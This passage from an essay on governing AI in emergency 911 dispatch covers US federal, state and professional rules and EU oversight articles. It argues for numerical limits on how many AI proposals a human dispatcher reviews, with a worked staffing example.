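American rules on emergency AI come from several levels of government. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Its memorandum governs federal agencies' own systems, so it does not bind a county 911 centre. ICS applies more widely, because federal preparedness assistance depends on its use. An agent that gives crews conflicting orders would violate the ICS principle of unity of command, whatever technology it uses.

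States and cities add their own rules. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system. The law would presumably cover a telephone assistant on a county's non-emergency line, but it is less clear whether it would cover software that listens silently and prompts a dispatcher. Seattle's surveillance ordinance shows that a city can require a public review, but also that a department may use a system for years without one.

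Professional bodies influence daily practice more directly. A 2020 standard from NENA, the US association for 911 professionals, sets a target of answering 90 per cent of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95 per cent within 20. The target protects callers but can conflict with careful review, because a dispatcher who spends 20 seconds checking an agent's proposal cannot answer another call in that time.

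In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, Ramos, a police chief in California, expects dispatchers to become supervisors who intervene in complex or high-risk situations while AI manages the routine ones. He recommends introducing AI in phases and warns that a rushed start could lead to delayed responses, preventable harm and lawsuits. If he is right about the new role, services will need standards for how much one person can supervise as well as for how quickly someone answers a call.

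### How much work may one overseer have?

In the 2024 text, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time an overseer must have for each decision or a maximum number of decisions she may handle in an hour. A lawyer could argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" in five seconds, or that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues. These arguments seem sound, but a centre planning its shifts cannot calculate a staffing level from them. The delayed technical standards could still supply a figure or a way of measuring one.

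The federal memorandum likewise leaves agencies to judge what oversight is suitable, and NENA's target limits how long callers wait but not how much a reviewer has to check. Numerical limits on reviewers' workload are possible in principle. EU law, for example, requires lorry drivers to take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours at the wheel. This rule is crude, because some drivers could safely go on for longer, but an inspector can check whether drivers have followed it.

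A service doesn't have to wait for legislators. It could add a line to its delegation matrix saying that reviews may occupy no more than 60 per cent of a dispatcher's time. If each review takes 20 seconds, she may receive at most 1.8 proposals a minute. A storm that produces 12 proposals a minute would then require seven dispatchers. (The 60 per cent is illustrative, and the service would have to find its own figure through tests.)

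Few centres could call in seven people at short notice. The head of a centre that couldn't would have to either slow the agent down, which delays help, or let it take more actions without review. Either choice might be right on a particular night. If the matrix included the limit, the head would have to make that choice beforehand and sign it. Otherwise, the dispatcher makes it herself by reading less of each proposal, and the log still records that she approved them all.
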